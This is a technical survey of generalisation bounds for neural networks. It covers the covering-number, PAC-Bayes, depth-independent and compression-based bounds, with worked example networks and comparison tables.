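A cover at a single accuracy would give a penalty that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). To get the faster rate of 1/√n, the proof uses Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covers of every accuracy. It writes each function as a member of a coarse cover plus a series of corrections from finer and finer covers. Finer covers have more members, but the corrections they supply are smaller, so they add little to the correlation with random signs. If N(ε) is the covering number at distance ε, the Rademacher complexity is at most

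4α/√n + (12/n) × ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to √n

for any α > 0. This applies to the ramp losses, for which √(ln N(ε)) is at most a constant times R‖X‖/(γε), up to a logarithm of the width. The integral of 1/ε is a logarithm, so choosing α = 1/n gives a complexity of order R‖X‖/(γn), up to logarithms. The margin bound of 2002 then turns this into a bound on the true error. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether a proof could reach the same result through Rademacher complexity alone, without covering numbers.

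### Several classes

The theorem contains no explicit factor for the number of classes. Since the margin is a difference between two outputs, moving the output vector by a distance t changes the margin by at most 2t, however many classes there are. The ramp loss then changes by at most 2t/γ, so a cover of the networks' outputs gives a cover of their losses.

Earlier multiclass proofs mostly bounded the Rademacher complexity of each output separately, which introduces a factor of √M for M classes. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's version had a larger factor, M(2M − 1). In the new theorem, the number of classes can still affect the bound through the last layer's weights. If that layer has M orthogonal rows of length 1, its spectral norm is 1 but its (2,1) norm is M.

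### Why the product of spectral norms has to stay

Bartlett and colleagues also proved a lower bound, by showing that ReLU networks can compute linear functions. To compute a·x, the first layer has two units with incoming weights a and −a. The middle layers copy the outputs of these units, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, giving max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x) = a·x.

The first layer has spectral norm √2 times the length of a, the middle layers have norm 1 and the last has norm √2. Networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most P can therefore compute every linear function with a weight vector of length up to P/2. The Rademacher complexity of those linear functions is at least a constant times P‖X‖/n, so any bound on the complexity of these networks must grow at least in proportion to P. (The printed theorem leaves out the division by n that the paper's own definition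 requires.)

The spectral norm of the product of the matrices can be much smaller than the product of their spectral norms, but it would not be a valid substitute. For example, suppose a network has one input x, two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and 1. Its two weight matrices multiply to zero, but the network computes |x|.

The lower bound does not show that the correction factor is necessary. For the network with identity layers, the product of spectral norms is 1 but R is 293, and the theorem does not show how much of this difference comes from the method of proof.

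### Experiments with AlexNet

To test whether spectral complexity reflects the difficulty of a task, Bartlett and colleagues trained a network based on AlexNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In every experiment they used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap was about 0.3 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones. The product of spectral norms followed the gap closely during training, whereas the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. After the gap levelled off, the product kept growing, but the product divided by the margin declined.

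They then compared the whole distributions of training margins for true and random labels on CIFAR-10. The two distributions separated only after normalisation, which divided each margin by R‖X‖/n, the quantity in the theorem without its logarithms. A normalised distribution further to the right corresponds to a smaller bound. The table shows where the normalised margins lay.

| Training data | Position of the normalised margins |
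|---|---|
| MNIST, true labels | Far to the right of CIFAR-10 with true labels |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | To the right of CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| CIFAR-100, true labels | About the same as CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| MNIST, random labels | Slightly to the left of CIFAR-10 with random labels |
| CIFAR-10, images replaced by random noise | To the left of CIFAR-10 with random labels |

The random images had the same means and correlations between pixels as the real ones. Most of the ordering is expected, since MNIST is easy and random labels contain nothing to learn. The CIFAR-100 result is less clear, though Bartlett and colleagues considered it consistent with the network's large test error on that data set. True labels still contain information that random labels do not, so the measure ranks these tasks only roughly.

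The distribution of normalised margins also converged between 10 and 160 passes through the data, even though the weights continued to grow. Weight decay at three strengths did not visibly shift the distribution. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that explicit regularisation has only a small effect on test error.

The experiments support the ratio of Lipschitz constant to margin more strongly than the exact form of R. The plots used the sum of all absolute weights instead of the (2,1) norm, and switching to the (2,1) or Frobenius norm made a negligible difference. The plots also compare positions without giving a value for the bound, so they do not test its size. Later studies examined spectral measures on many more networks.

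In a smaller experiment, random noise changed the predicted label in 5.86 per cent of cases for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, and in 0.04 per cent for images with large margins. This fits the role of the Lipschitz constant. The theorem does not explain why training produces large margins, and Bartlett and colleagues listed this among the open problems.

### A proof that adds noise to the weights

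In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) derived a similar bound for ReLU networks without using covering numbers. They reasoned that if a network's predictions stay about the same when its weights are randomly perturbed, the exact weights matter less, and the network should generalise better.

They start from a PAC-Bayes theorem. Let w be the list of all trained weights and u a list of random changes. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution of weights, called the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the distribution of w + u lies from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

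average true error of the noisy network ≤ its average training error + 2√(2(KL + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1))

This statement concerns a network with random weights. To obtain one about the trained network itself, they use the margin. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every input of length at most B. Then

true error ≤ margin error at γ + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1))

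The proof keeps only the noise that satisfies this condition, so each margin changes by less than γ/2. Whenever the trained network makes a mistake, the noisy network therefore has a margin below γ/2. On the training set, wherever the noisy network has a margin below γ/2, the trained one has a margin below γ. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy network's margin error at γ/2 therefore bounds the trained network's true error by its training margin error at γ plus a term that depends on KL. Discarding the rest of the noise increases KL to at most 2(KL + 1), which accounts for the larger constant.

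### How much noise a network can tolerate

The remaining task is to find the largest noise that satisfies the condition. Let U_i be the change to W_i, with a spectral norm of at most ‖W_i‖/L. Neyshabur and colleagues show that the output then moves by at most

e·B × (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖)

The argument bounds the error layer by layer, much as the covering proof does. Each layer multiplies the existing error by at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_i‖ and adds a new error of at most ‖U_i‖ times the size of its input. The factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to at most e.

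Because the ReLU allows it, we can rescale the layers until they all have the same spectral norm, β. The noise consists of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation τ, one for each weight. With probability at least 1/2, the noise matrix in every layer has a spectral norm of at most τ√(2h·ln(4Lh)). The output then moves by at most γ/4 if

τ = γ / (42·L·B·β^(L−1)·√(h·ln(4Lh)))

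If the prior is Gaussian noise of the same strength around zero, KL is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2τ². Substituting τ gives a penalty of order

(B/(γ√n)) × L√(h·ln(Lh)) × (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) × √(F₁²/‖W₁‖² + … + F_L²/‖W_L‖²)

where F_i is the Frobenius norm of W_i, plus a confidence term. One difficulty remains, because τ depends on β and the prior must not depend on the training result. The proof therefore prepares a grid of possible values of β, divides δ among them and uses a value within a factor of 1 ± 1/L of the true one. The grid needs only about L·n^(1/(2L)) points, because the bound is trivially true for very small and very large β.

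For the two example networks, the bound requires τ to be about 0.0003, but their non-zero weights are all 1. The table compares the resulting measures of weight size, without constants and logarithms. The last row gives the corresponding figure for parameter counting, which is Lh because the VC dimension of these networks grows roughly as L²h².

| Measure | Identity layers | Single-entry layers |
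|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity, zero references | 293 | 5.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 425 | 52 |
| Parameter counting | 300 | 300 |

For the network with identity layers, neither norm bound is much better than parameter counting. Neyshabur and colleagues show that this is typical of matrices that stretch all directions equally. Even in the most favourable case, when the product of spectral norms times B/γ is about 1, their bound improves on parameter counting only if the Frobenius norms are well below √(h/L) times the spectral norms. The weight matrices must therefore have some structure, such as low rank or few active units, that matrices with independent random entries lack.

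### Comparing the two proofs

When Neyshabur and colleagues first released their PAC-Bayes bound, neither it nor the bound by Bartlett and colleagues was always better. The original version of Bartlett's theorem used the sum of the absolute values of all weights in a layer. For a dense h × h matrix with entries of equal size, this sum is h times the Frobenius norm, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound has a factor of only √h. The revised theorem replaced the sum with the (2,1) norm, which is never more than √h times the Frobenius norm.

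Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound is always at least as good as theirs. Bartlett and colleagues derive the PAC-Bayes bound from their theorem with two standard inequalities, ignoring logarithms of the width.

This ranking ignores constants, which can reverse it. With the constants in the published proofs and n = 60,000, the covering argument gives penalties of about 5,000 and 89 for the two networks, and the PAC-Bayes argument gives about 550 and 67. All four are vacuous, but the PAC-Bayes bound, ranked as weaker, is smaller for both networks. Its proof is also simpler and easier to modify, since one can change the prior or the noise without redoing the rest of the proof.

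### Noise that differs between directions

The proof adds noise of equal strength to every weight, although some weights matter more than others. In the network with identity layers, small changes to the units that the output does not depend on have almost no effect, but the proof gives these units the same noise as the units that determine the output. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, published in January 2026, lets the noise vary in strength with direction and be correlated across weights.

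The method describes the network's response to noise with a sensitivity matrix S, chosen so that the output never moves by more than the length of the vector Su. It then looks for the noise covariance, the matrix of variances and correlations, that makes KL smallest while keeping the length of Su below γ/4 with probability at least 1/2. A slightly simplified version of this problem has an exact solution. In a direction that S stretches by a factor s, the noise variance is proportional to

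1 / (1 + 65·‖w‖²s²/γ²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Directions that do not affect the output keep the full variance, and sensitive directions receive less. Reducing the noise in sensitive directions increases one part of KL but allows a higher overall noise level, which reduces the part that depends on the size of the weights.

The benefit depends on the choice of S. The simplest choice treats all the weights in a layer alike and replaces the factor h·ln(Lh) under the square root of the 2017 bound with h². For L = 3 and h = 100, the factor is 10,000 instead of about 570, so the penalty is roughly four times larger, ignoring constants. The bound is looser because it uses the Frobenius norm of the noise matrix, which is much larger than its spectral norm in a wide layer, but it removes the logarithm of the depth. For residual networks, a similar choice of S replaces each spectral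 norm with ‖W_i‖ + 1, where the 1 accounts for the copied input. Other choices use the repeated weights of convolutional networks.

For fully connected networks, a low-rank S could give the largest improvement. If a network has K outputs, small changes to a layer's weights at a given input can affect the outputs in at most K independent directions. The resulting bound replaces h·ln(Lh) with K. For the two example networks, which each have one output, the PAC-Bayes measure falls from 425 to 43 and from 52 to 5.2.

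However, the proof of the low-rank bound approximates the network's response as linear and ignores the resulting error. The K directions also vary from input to input, while the margin argument requires the same draw of noise to be harmless on all inputs. Until a proof resolves both problems, the low-rank result is only an estimate of what better-shaped noise could achieve.

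## Which norms remove the dependence on depth and width, 2017 to 2023

Spectral-norm bounds avoid a factor of 2 per layer, but they still grow with depth when the product of the norms is fixed. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) asked how much of this growth is necessary and which norms remove it.

### A chain of single units

Their test case is a ReLU network with one unit in every layer. The first unit computes σ(w₁·x). Each later unit multiplies its input by a single weight and applies the ReLU again. If all these later weights are positive, the chain computes σ(w·x), where w is w₁ multiplied by all of them. If any is negative, the output is always zero. A chain of 100 layers therefore computes the same functions as a single unit.

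Let M be an upper bound on the product of the norm of w₁ and the absolute values of the later weights. Then the complexity of the class is at most a constant times MB/√n at any depth, as for linear functions. A good bound based on products of norms should also not depend on the length of the chain.

The earlier bounds fail this test. In a chain, each layer's Frobenius, spectral and (2,1) norms are equal, so all the products equal M and any further factor comes from depth. The 2015 bound doubles with each activation, which adds a factor of about 1,000,000 at 20 layers. Spectral complexity has a factor of L^(3/2), or about 89 at the same depth, and the PAC-Bayes bound grows at least as fast. With MB/γ = 1 and n = 60,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the spectral penalty reaches 1 at 39 layers, compared with 0.004 for a single unit.

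### Moving the contraction inside a logarithm

The 2015 proof starts at the output and removes one layer at a time. Suppose the last layer has Frobenius norm at most F_L, and let f(x) be the list of numbers entering the activation below it. Removing the layer leaves F_L times the length of the vector

s₁σ(f(x₁)) + … + s_nσ(f(x_n))

where s₁, …, s_n are the random signs. Contraction then removes the activation, at the cost of a factor of 2 that this step cannot avoid in general.

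Golowich and colleagues keep the factor but change what it multiplies. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. For any λ > 0, therefore,

n·R(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln(average of the largest e^(λ·C))

where C is a network's correlation with the signs, s₁f(x₁) + … + s_nf(x_n). They then remove the layers inside the exponential. Each step multiplies the exponent by the layer's Frobenius norm and the average of the exponentials by 2. If P is the product of the limits on the Frobenius norms and Z is the length of s₁x₁ + … + s_nx_n, the result after L layers is

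n·R(F) ≤ (1/λ) · ln(2^L × average of e^(λPZ))

The logarithm turns 2^L into L·ln 2, so each layer now adds (ln 2)/λ instead of doubling the bound. The remaining average is easy to control. Z is at most B√n on average, and reversing one sign changes it by at most 2B, so it seldom strays far from its average. This gives

n·R(F) ≤ (L·ln 2)/λ + PB√n + λP²B²n/2

A larger λ makes the depth term smaller but the last term larger. The best choice is λ = √(2L·ln 2)/(PB√n), which gives

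R(F) ≤ PB·(√(2L·ln 2) + 1)/√n

Leaving out constants, the factor for 20 layers falls from about 1,000,000 to √20 ≈ 4.5. With the constants in this formula, the new factor is 6.3.

A function that grows faster than the exponential has an inverse that grows more slowly than the logarithm, so using one might make the dependence on depth even milder. But the proof would then need to control the average of that function at PZ, which is difficult.

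The same technique works for per-unit ℓ1 norms. If layer j has a limit of A_j and no input coordinate exceeds B in absolute value, then

R(F) ≤ 2B · A₁⋯A_L · √(L + 1 + ln d)/√n

This version holds for any activation that maps 0 to 0 and has Lipschitz constant 1, so it doesn't need the ReLU's rescaling property. It therefore removes the factor of 2 per layer that Koltchinskii and Panchenko's bound had for activations that are not odd. In their path-norm version, Gonon and colleagues remove one unit at a time, because networks with skip connections may have no clear layers to remove.

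These theorems fix the norm limits in advance. Applying them to a sequence of limits on the product of the norms, each double the last, extends them to trained networks and loosens the bounds only slightly. The bounds can loosen more when they limit each layer separately. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this step adds a factor of √L to one such bound, which also limits the ranks of the layers.

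### Three norms on the example networks

The two three-layer example networks, which both compute max(0, x₁), show how much the choice of norm matters. The table adds a five-layer version in which the first four layers are identity matrices. All three networks have 100 inputs and width 100. The values in the table omit constants and other logarithms.

| Measure | Identity layers, L = 3 | Single-entry layers, L = 3 | Identity layers, L = 5 |
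|---|---|---|---|
| √L × product of Frobenius norms | 173 | 1.7 | 22,400 |
| Spectral complexity, zero references | 293 | 5.2 | 814 |
| √(L + ln d) × product of largest per-unit ℓ1 norms | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The Frobenius bound is smaller than spectral complexity for both three-layer networks but 27 times larger for the five-layer one. Each additional identity layer multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by 10 but only adds a term to the correction factor in spectral complexity. So although the Frobenius bound improves the explicit dependence on depth to √L, it is not always smaller.

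The ℓ1 bound is small for all three networks because every unit has at most one incoming weight, of size 1. It also measures an input by its largest absolute coordinate instead of its Euclidean length, which can reach 28 for an image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. But the ℓ1 norm still penalises units with many small weights, as it did in Bartlett's bound.

The new proofs also have much smaller constants. With B = γ = 1, n = 60,000 and norm limits fixed in advance, combining the Frobenius theorem with the 2002 margin bound gives penalties of about 5.0 and 0.05 for the two three-layer networks. The ℓ1 theorem gives about 0.10 for both. The covering and PAC-Bayes proofs gave at least 67 for the same networks.

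### Approximating a deep network by a shallow one

The remaining factor of √L is larger than necessary for the chain of single units. To remove it, Golowich and colleagues showed that a very deep network with controlled norms must have a layer whose weight matrix is close to a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose outputs are all multiples of a single vector.

For example, suppose each layer multiplies two numbers by fixed factors, uses no activation and has Frobenius norm 1. If both factors are about 0.71 in every layer, 20 layers shrink both numbers about a thousandfold. If the factors are instead 1 and 0, the first number passes through unchanged, but each layer's matrix has rank one.

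A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm, with equality only for a rank-one matrix. Let P be an upper limit on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and Γ a lower limit on the product of their spectral norms. The layers' ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm then multiply to at most P/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (P/Γ)^(1/r). For P/Γ = 10 and r = 100, this limit is 1.023. Replacing that layer with its best rank-one approximation changes the output by at most 22 per cent of the largest output that the spectral norms allow.

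A rank-one layer reduces its input to a single number, and the rest of the network is a function of that number. That function's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The deep network is therefore close to a network with at most r layers followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable.

Functions on the interval from −1 to 1 that map 0 to 0 and have Lipschitz constant 1 can be approximated to any given accuracy by a relatively small set of functions. To approximate one within 0.1, we can divide the interval into 20 steps and record whether the function roughly rises, falls or stays level on each. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible records, and the natural logarithm of this number is only about 22. Composing a class with all functions of this kind multiplies its complexity by at most a constant times ln^(3/2)(n) and adds at most a term of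 order 1/√n.

The last step is to choose r. The complexity of the shallow part grows as √(r/n), while the approximation error shrinks as √(ln(P/Γ)/r). Balancing the two, and keeping the earlier bound as an alternative, gives a complexity for the losses of at most a constant times

(PB/γ) × the smaller of ln^(3/4)(n)·√(ln(P/Γ))/n^(1/4) and √(L/n)

where ln(P/Γ) counts as 1 if it is smaller. (The proof gives its fourth root, which is slightly better than the square root in the published statement.) The first expression contains neither depth nor width, so for fixed P and Γ the number of examples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the network.

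For two-class networks, we can set the lower limit Γ to γ/B. This excludes only networks whose spectral norms multiply to less than γ/B, which cannot reach a margin of γ on any example and so have a margin error of 1.

The depth-free penalty shrinks more slowly with n than the √L bound, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. At n = 60,000, with constants left out and ln(P/Γ) = 1, the depth-free expression is smaller than the √L one only beyond about 8,900 layers. Golowich and colleagues also derived a depth-free version of the spectral-complexity bound. When the Frobenius norms are controlled as well, it shrinks only as n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples.

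The more serious limitation is the assumption that P stays bounded as the network gets deeper. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, P is 2^L, and the factor of 1,000,000 at 20 layers returns. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption quite restrictive in practice and present their result as a first example of limits on norms that make a bound independent of network size.

### Where the factor √L remains

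Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, refined the √L bound without slowing its rate in n. Let q_i be the product of the first i layers' spectral norms divided by the product of their Frobenius norms, with q₀ = 1. If the norm limits are fixed in advance, then

R(F) ≤ 15PB·√(q₀ + q₁ + … + q_{L−1})/√n

The sum is at most L. For identity layers of width 100, each q_i is a tenth of the one before, so the sum stays below 1.12 at any depth.

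Sellke removes the layers in blocks. Between blocks, the proof uses the fact that reversing one sign changes the correlation by an amount that depends on the spectral norms, which can be much smaller than the Frobenius norms. The correlation then fluctuates less, so the proof can use a larger λ, which reduces the amount each layer adds to the bound.

The gain is limited. For identity layers, the constant 15 keeps the refined bound above the original until the network has about 160 layers, and P is already extremely large by then. More generally, the sum stays small when the Frobenius norms are well above the spectral norms, but P then grows much faster than the network's Lipschitz bound. In the chain of single units, every q_i is 1, so the bound again has the factor √L.

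For the ℓ1 path norm, depth may matter even less than √L suggests. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) studied ReLU networks of unlimited width whose path norm is at most 1. With one input variable, extra layers enlarge the class of functions by at most a constant factor, so its complexity has a bound that does not depend on depth. With several input variables, their bound still contains √(L + ln d), and they do not know how much the deep classes contain beyond the two-layer one. They give examples of functions that need three layers, but know of none that need more.

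Their result also shows that a network with a small path norm cannot oscillate rapidly along a straight line, in any number of dimensions. Deep networks can produce rapid oscillations with few units, but they do so by using weights that amplify the signal from layer to layer, which makes the product of norms large.

### Why spectral norms cannot remove the width

Spectral norms would avoid the exponential growth for identity layers, since each has a spectral norm of 1. If the number of inputs d is fixed, controlling spectral norms is enough to remove the dependence on depth and width. Golowich and colleagues point out that a network whose spectral norms have a bounded product belongs to the class of functions with a given Lipschitz constant, which gives a penalty proportional to 1/n^(1/d) for n examples, whatever the depth or width. For 784 pixels and 60,000 examples, however, n^(1/d) is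 only 1.014, and halving the penalty would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples.

They proved that controlling spectral norms is not enough to give a bound independent of d. Their construction has a diagonal first layer with h entries, then outputs the largest of the h results. The data consist of h different inputs, each with one non-zero coordinate and repeated n/h times. Each input has its own weight, which can be set to 1 or −1 according to the random signs attached to its copies. The spectral norm stays at 1, but the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times B√(h/n), which is √h times larger than for linear functions of the same norm.

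The result covers the family of Schatten p-norms. The Schatten p-norm of a matrix is the ℓ_p norm of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm, and p = ∞ gives the spectral norm. For every p above 2, a factor of h^(1/2 − 1/p) in the width h is unavoidable, so the Frobenius norm is the weakest in this family that can remove the dependence on width. Even for the Frobenius norm, the complexity must grow at least in proportion to the product of the layers' norms times B/√n.

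This lower bound leaves two gaps. First, the step that picks the largest number is not an ordinary activation, which acts on each unit separately. Second, a large Rademacher complexity does not always mean that learning is hard, because it grows with the size of the outputs, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. For example, for linear functions of 10 inputs with weight vectors of length up to 100 and B and γ both equal to 1, the Rademacher bound gives a sample size of order 10,000, but the fat-shattering dimension is at most 10.

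A large fat-shattering dimension is stronger evidence. It implies that for some distributions every learning algorithm needs a correspondingly large number of examples.

### What Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved

In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Nathan Srebro closed both gaps for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. Let b limit the length of the output weight vector and S the spectral norm of the hidden layer. If there are enough input dimensions, these networks can γ-shatter at least

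c·(bSB/γ)²·h

points for some constant c, provided that this number is large enough. For linear functions of the same norm, the corresponding number is of order (bSB/γ)², without the factor h.

The proof uses k perpendicular inputs of length B, each marked "above" or "below". For an input marked "below", the hidden weights send 0 to every hidden unit. For an input marked "above", they send +δ to about half the units and −δ to the others, in a random pattern. All the output weights are b/√h. With a linear activation, the positive and negative signals would roughly cancel. The ReLU removes the negative ones, so the output is about b√h·δ/2 for inputs marked "above" and 0 for the rest.

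The random signs keep the spectral norm small. For example, a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix whose entries are randomly +0.01 or −0.01 has a spectral norm of about 2. Taking absolute values makes every entry 0.01 and raises the norm to 100. An activation with a kink at zero can therefore produce large outputs from a layer with a small spectral norm.

Vardi and colleagues also showed that the Frobenius norm is sufficient. If it is at most F, then for any activation that maps 0 to 0 and has Lipschitz constant ρ,

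R(F) ≤ constant × ρbFB·(1 + ln^(3/2)(n))/√n

In R(F), F stands for the class of networks. Earlier Frobenius bounds relied on rescaling, which preserves the shape of a ReLU but changes that of a function such as tanh. The new proof handles all the resulting shapes at once by treating them as Lipschitz functions of one variable, the class used in the rank-one argument. A matrix with h rows and spectral norm S can have a Frobenius norm as large as S√h. When it does, the lower bound becomes c·(bFB/γ)², which matches the upper bound up to logarithms. Lei and Xie later used a path norm measured from the initial weights to prove upper and lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer that match up to a constant factor.

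The matching bounds apply when the number of inputs, d, can be arbitrarily large. For fixed d, Vardi and colleagues proved only that networks with a limited Frobenius norm can shatter about (bFB/γ)·√d points, or hd if that is smaller. With bFB/γ = 100 and d = 100, this is about 1,000 points for a wide network, while the upper bound corresponds to about 10,000. They left open whether fixing the number of inputs makes learning easier.

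The lower bound relies on the ReLU's kink at zero. If the activation is smooth enough to have a rapidly converging power series, the spectral norm alone gives a bound that does not depend on width. This bound is of little use for functions that closely resemble the ReLU. Vardi and colleagues consider a smooth version of the ReLU with adjustable sharpness. For SB = 1, the factor that multiplies b/√n in their bound is at most about 2 at sharpness 1 and about 13,700 at sharpness 3. The factor grows without limit as the function approaches the ReLU.

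### Deeper networks

Vardi and colleagues conjectured that the existing bounds for deeper networks are loose. Magen and Shamir (2023) found in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others is enough for a bound independent of depth and width. They approximate the first layer by a low-rank matrix, so that the rest of the network becomes a Lipschitz function of a limited number of variables. This extends the rank-one idea, but a Lipschitz function of many variables is much harder to learn than a function of one variable.

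If K is the product of the later layers' spectral norms, F the Frobenius norm of the first layer and B = 1, reducing the Rademacher complexity to ε takes at most

n = (KF/ε)^(c·K²F²/ε²)

examples for some constant c. With KF = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, this is 10¹⁰⁰. Magen and Shamir proved that exponential growth is unavoidable if an arbitrary fixed Lipschitz function can follow the first layer. Their construction uses a specially designed function, so ordinary ReLU networks might need far fewer examples.

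They also extended the Frobenius bound for general Lipschitz activations from one hidden layer to any depth. This bound does not depend on width and shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, but it multiplies both the Frobenius and the spectral norms of the layers. It also contains a factor of (ln n)^(3(L − 1)/2), which is about 1.8 million for five layers and 60,000 examples.

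## Bounds that measure the trained network on its own data, 2018 to 2026

A network stretches an input by the full product of its layers' spectral norms only if every layer stretches that input as much as it can. In a trained network, different layers usually stretch different directions. The 2017 lower bound shows that any Rademacher bound for networks constrained only by their spectral norms must include this product. From 2018, researchers avoided the product by also measuring how the trained network acts on its training data.

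### How far the product can exceed the actual stretching

Let W₁ be the 2×2 matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and let W₂ be the matrix that halves the first and doubles the second. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4, but applying W₁ and then W₂ leaves every vector unchanged. A 20-layer ReLU network that alternates between these matrices has a product of spectral norms of 2²⁰, or about one million, yet it returns every input with positive coordinates unchanged.

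The Jacobian captures the actual stretching at a given input, and is the matrix that describes how small changes in one layer's values affect a later layer's values. In a ReLU network, it is the product of the weight matrices between the two layers, leaving out the units that output zero. Its spectral norm is at most the product of the matrices' spectral norms. In the 20-layer example, the Jacobian from input to output has spectral norm 1.

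The difference matters for real networks. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports that weight matrices in practice have spectral norms as large as 2 or 3. Over ten layers, the product of such norms is roughly 1,000 to 59,000.

### Compressing a network in which noise fades

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added random noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10 per cent as long as the layer's input vector, and the relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above. In a network that reduces noise in this way, rounding the weights also has little effect on the output, so a shorter description of the weights should be enough.

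To turn this into a bound, suppose that a simpler network g has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, and that its outputs on the training examples differ from those of the trained network f by less than γ/2. There are only r^q such networks, so the argument for finite classes gives, apart from a confidence term,

true error of g ≤ margin error of f at γ + constant × √(q·ln r/n)

(The published definition allows a difference of γ per output, which is twice what the argument permits.)

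The noise fades because it spreads evenly over all directions, while the data tend to lie in directions that the weights amplify. Let z be the list of values entering a layer with weight matrix W. If each coordinate of z receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ‖z‖, the expected squared error of the output, relative to the squared length of Wz, is

‖W‖_F²·‖z‖² / ‖Wz‖²

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For W₁ above, this is 1.06 if z is (1, 0) and 17 if z is (0, 1).

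The layer cushion μ_i is the largest number for which ‖W_i z‖ ≥ μ_i·‖W_i‖_F·‖z‖ holds on every training example. A layer with a larger cushion is less sensitive to noise. W₁ would have a cushion of 0.97 if all the data lay along the first axis and 0.24 if they all lay along the second.

The interlayer cushion between layers i and j is defined the same way, with the Jacobian between the two layers replacing W_i and the pre-activation values of layer i replacing z. Let ν_i be the smallest interlayer cushion from layer i to itself or any later layer. If layer i has width h, ν_i is at most 1/√h, because the Jacobian from a layer to itself is the identity.

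Let c be the largest factor by which the ReLU shortens any layer's list of values on the training data. Up to constants and logarithms, Arora and colleagues proved that

true error of the compressed network ≤ margin error of the original at γ + (c·L·M/(γ√n)) × √(1/(μ₁²ν₁²) + … + 1/(μ_L²ν_L²))

where M is the length of the longest output vector on the training data. The theorem also requires the network to respond almost linearly to the errors that compression creates.

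The compression method draws k random matrices with entries of +1 and −1 before seeing the data. For each weight matrix it stores only k numbers, each the sum of the entrywise products of the weight matrix and one random matrix. It then approximates the original weights by multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results. The error behaves much like Gaussian noise, so the cushions limit its effect on the output.

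The table compares the number of weights in seven layers of VGG-19 with the effective number in a version of the bound for convolutional networks. The network classified 92.45 per cent of held-out images correctly. The effective numbers leave out depth, constants and logarithms.

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
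| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers compress to between 1 and 3 per cent of their size, but layers 4 and 6 need more numbers than they have weights. The seven effective numbers add up to about 4.2 million. With 50,000 training images, √(4,200,000/50,000) is about 9, so the bound is vacuous even without the omitted factors. It is still much smaller than earlier bounds, the closest of which, based on spectral norms, gave a corresponding value of about 10¹⁵.

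The cushions also reflect how well a network generalises. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with shuffled ones. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions, and its activations shrank the signal less. When VGG-19 was trained, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had almost reached zero, though not to the same extent.

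The main drawback of this approach is that the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original one that people intend to use. The two networks agree on the training data, but the proof does not show that they agree on new inputs. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, later extended the bounds to the original network with a new compression framework.

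### Carrying conditions over to new data

Nagarajan and Kolter had already used PAC-Bayes noise in 2019 to obtain a different bound for the original network. The 2017 PAC-Bayes proof requires random changes to the weights that are harmless on every possible input at once, which brings in the spectral product. Nagarajan and Kolter require only that, for each input separately, most random changes are harmless.

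For this to hold for a given input, the values in each hidden layer must not be too large, the Jacobians between layers must be small, and no unit's pre-activation, the number entering its ReLU, can be too close to zero. If it were, a change in the weights could switch the unit on or off. We can check these conditions on the training data, but assuming them for new data would defeat the purpose of a generalisation bound.

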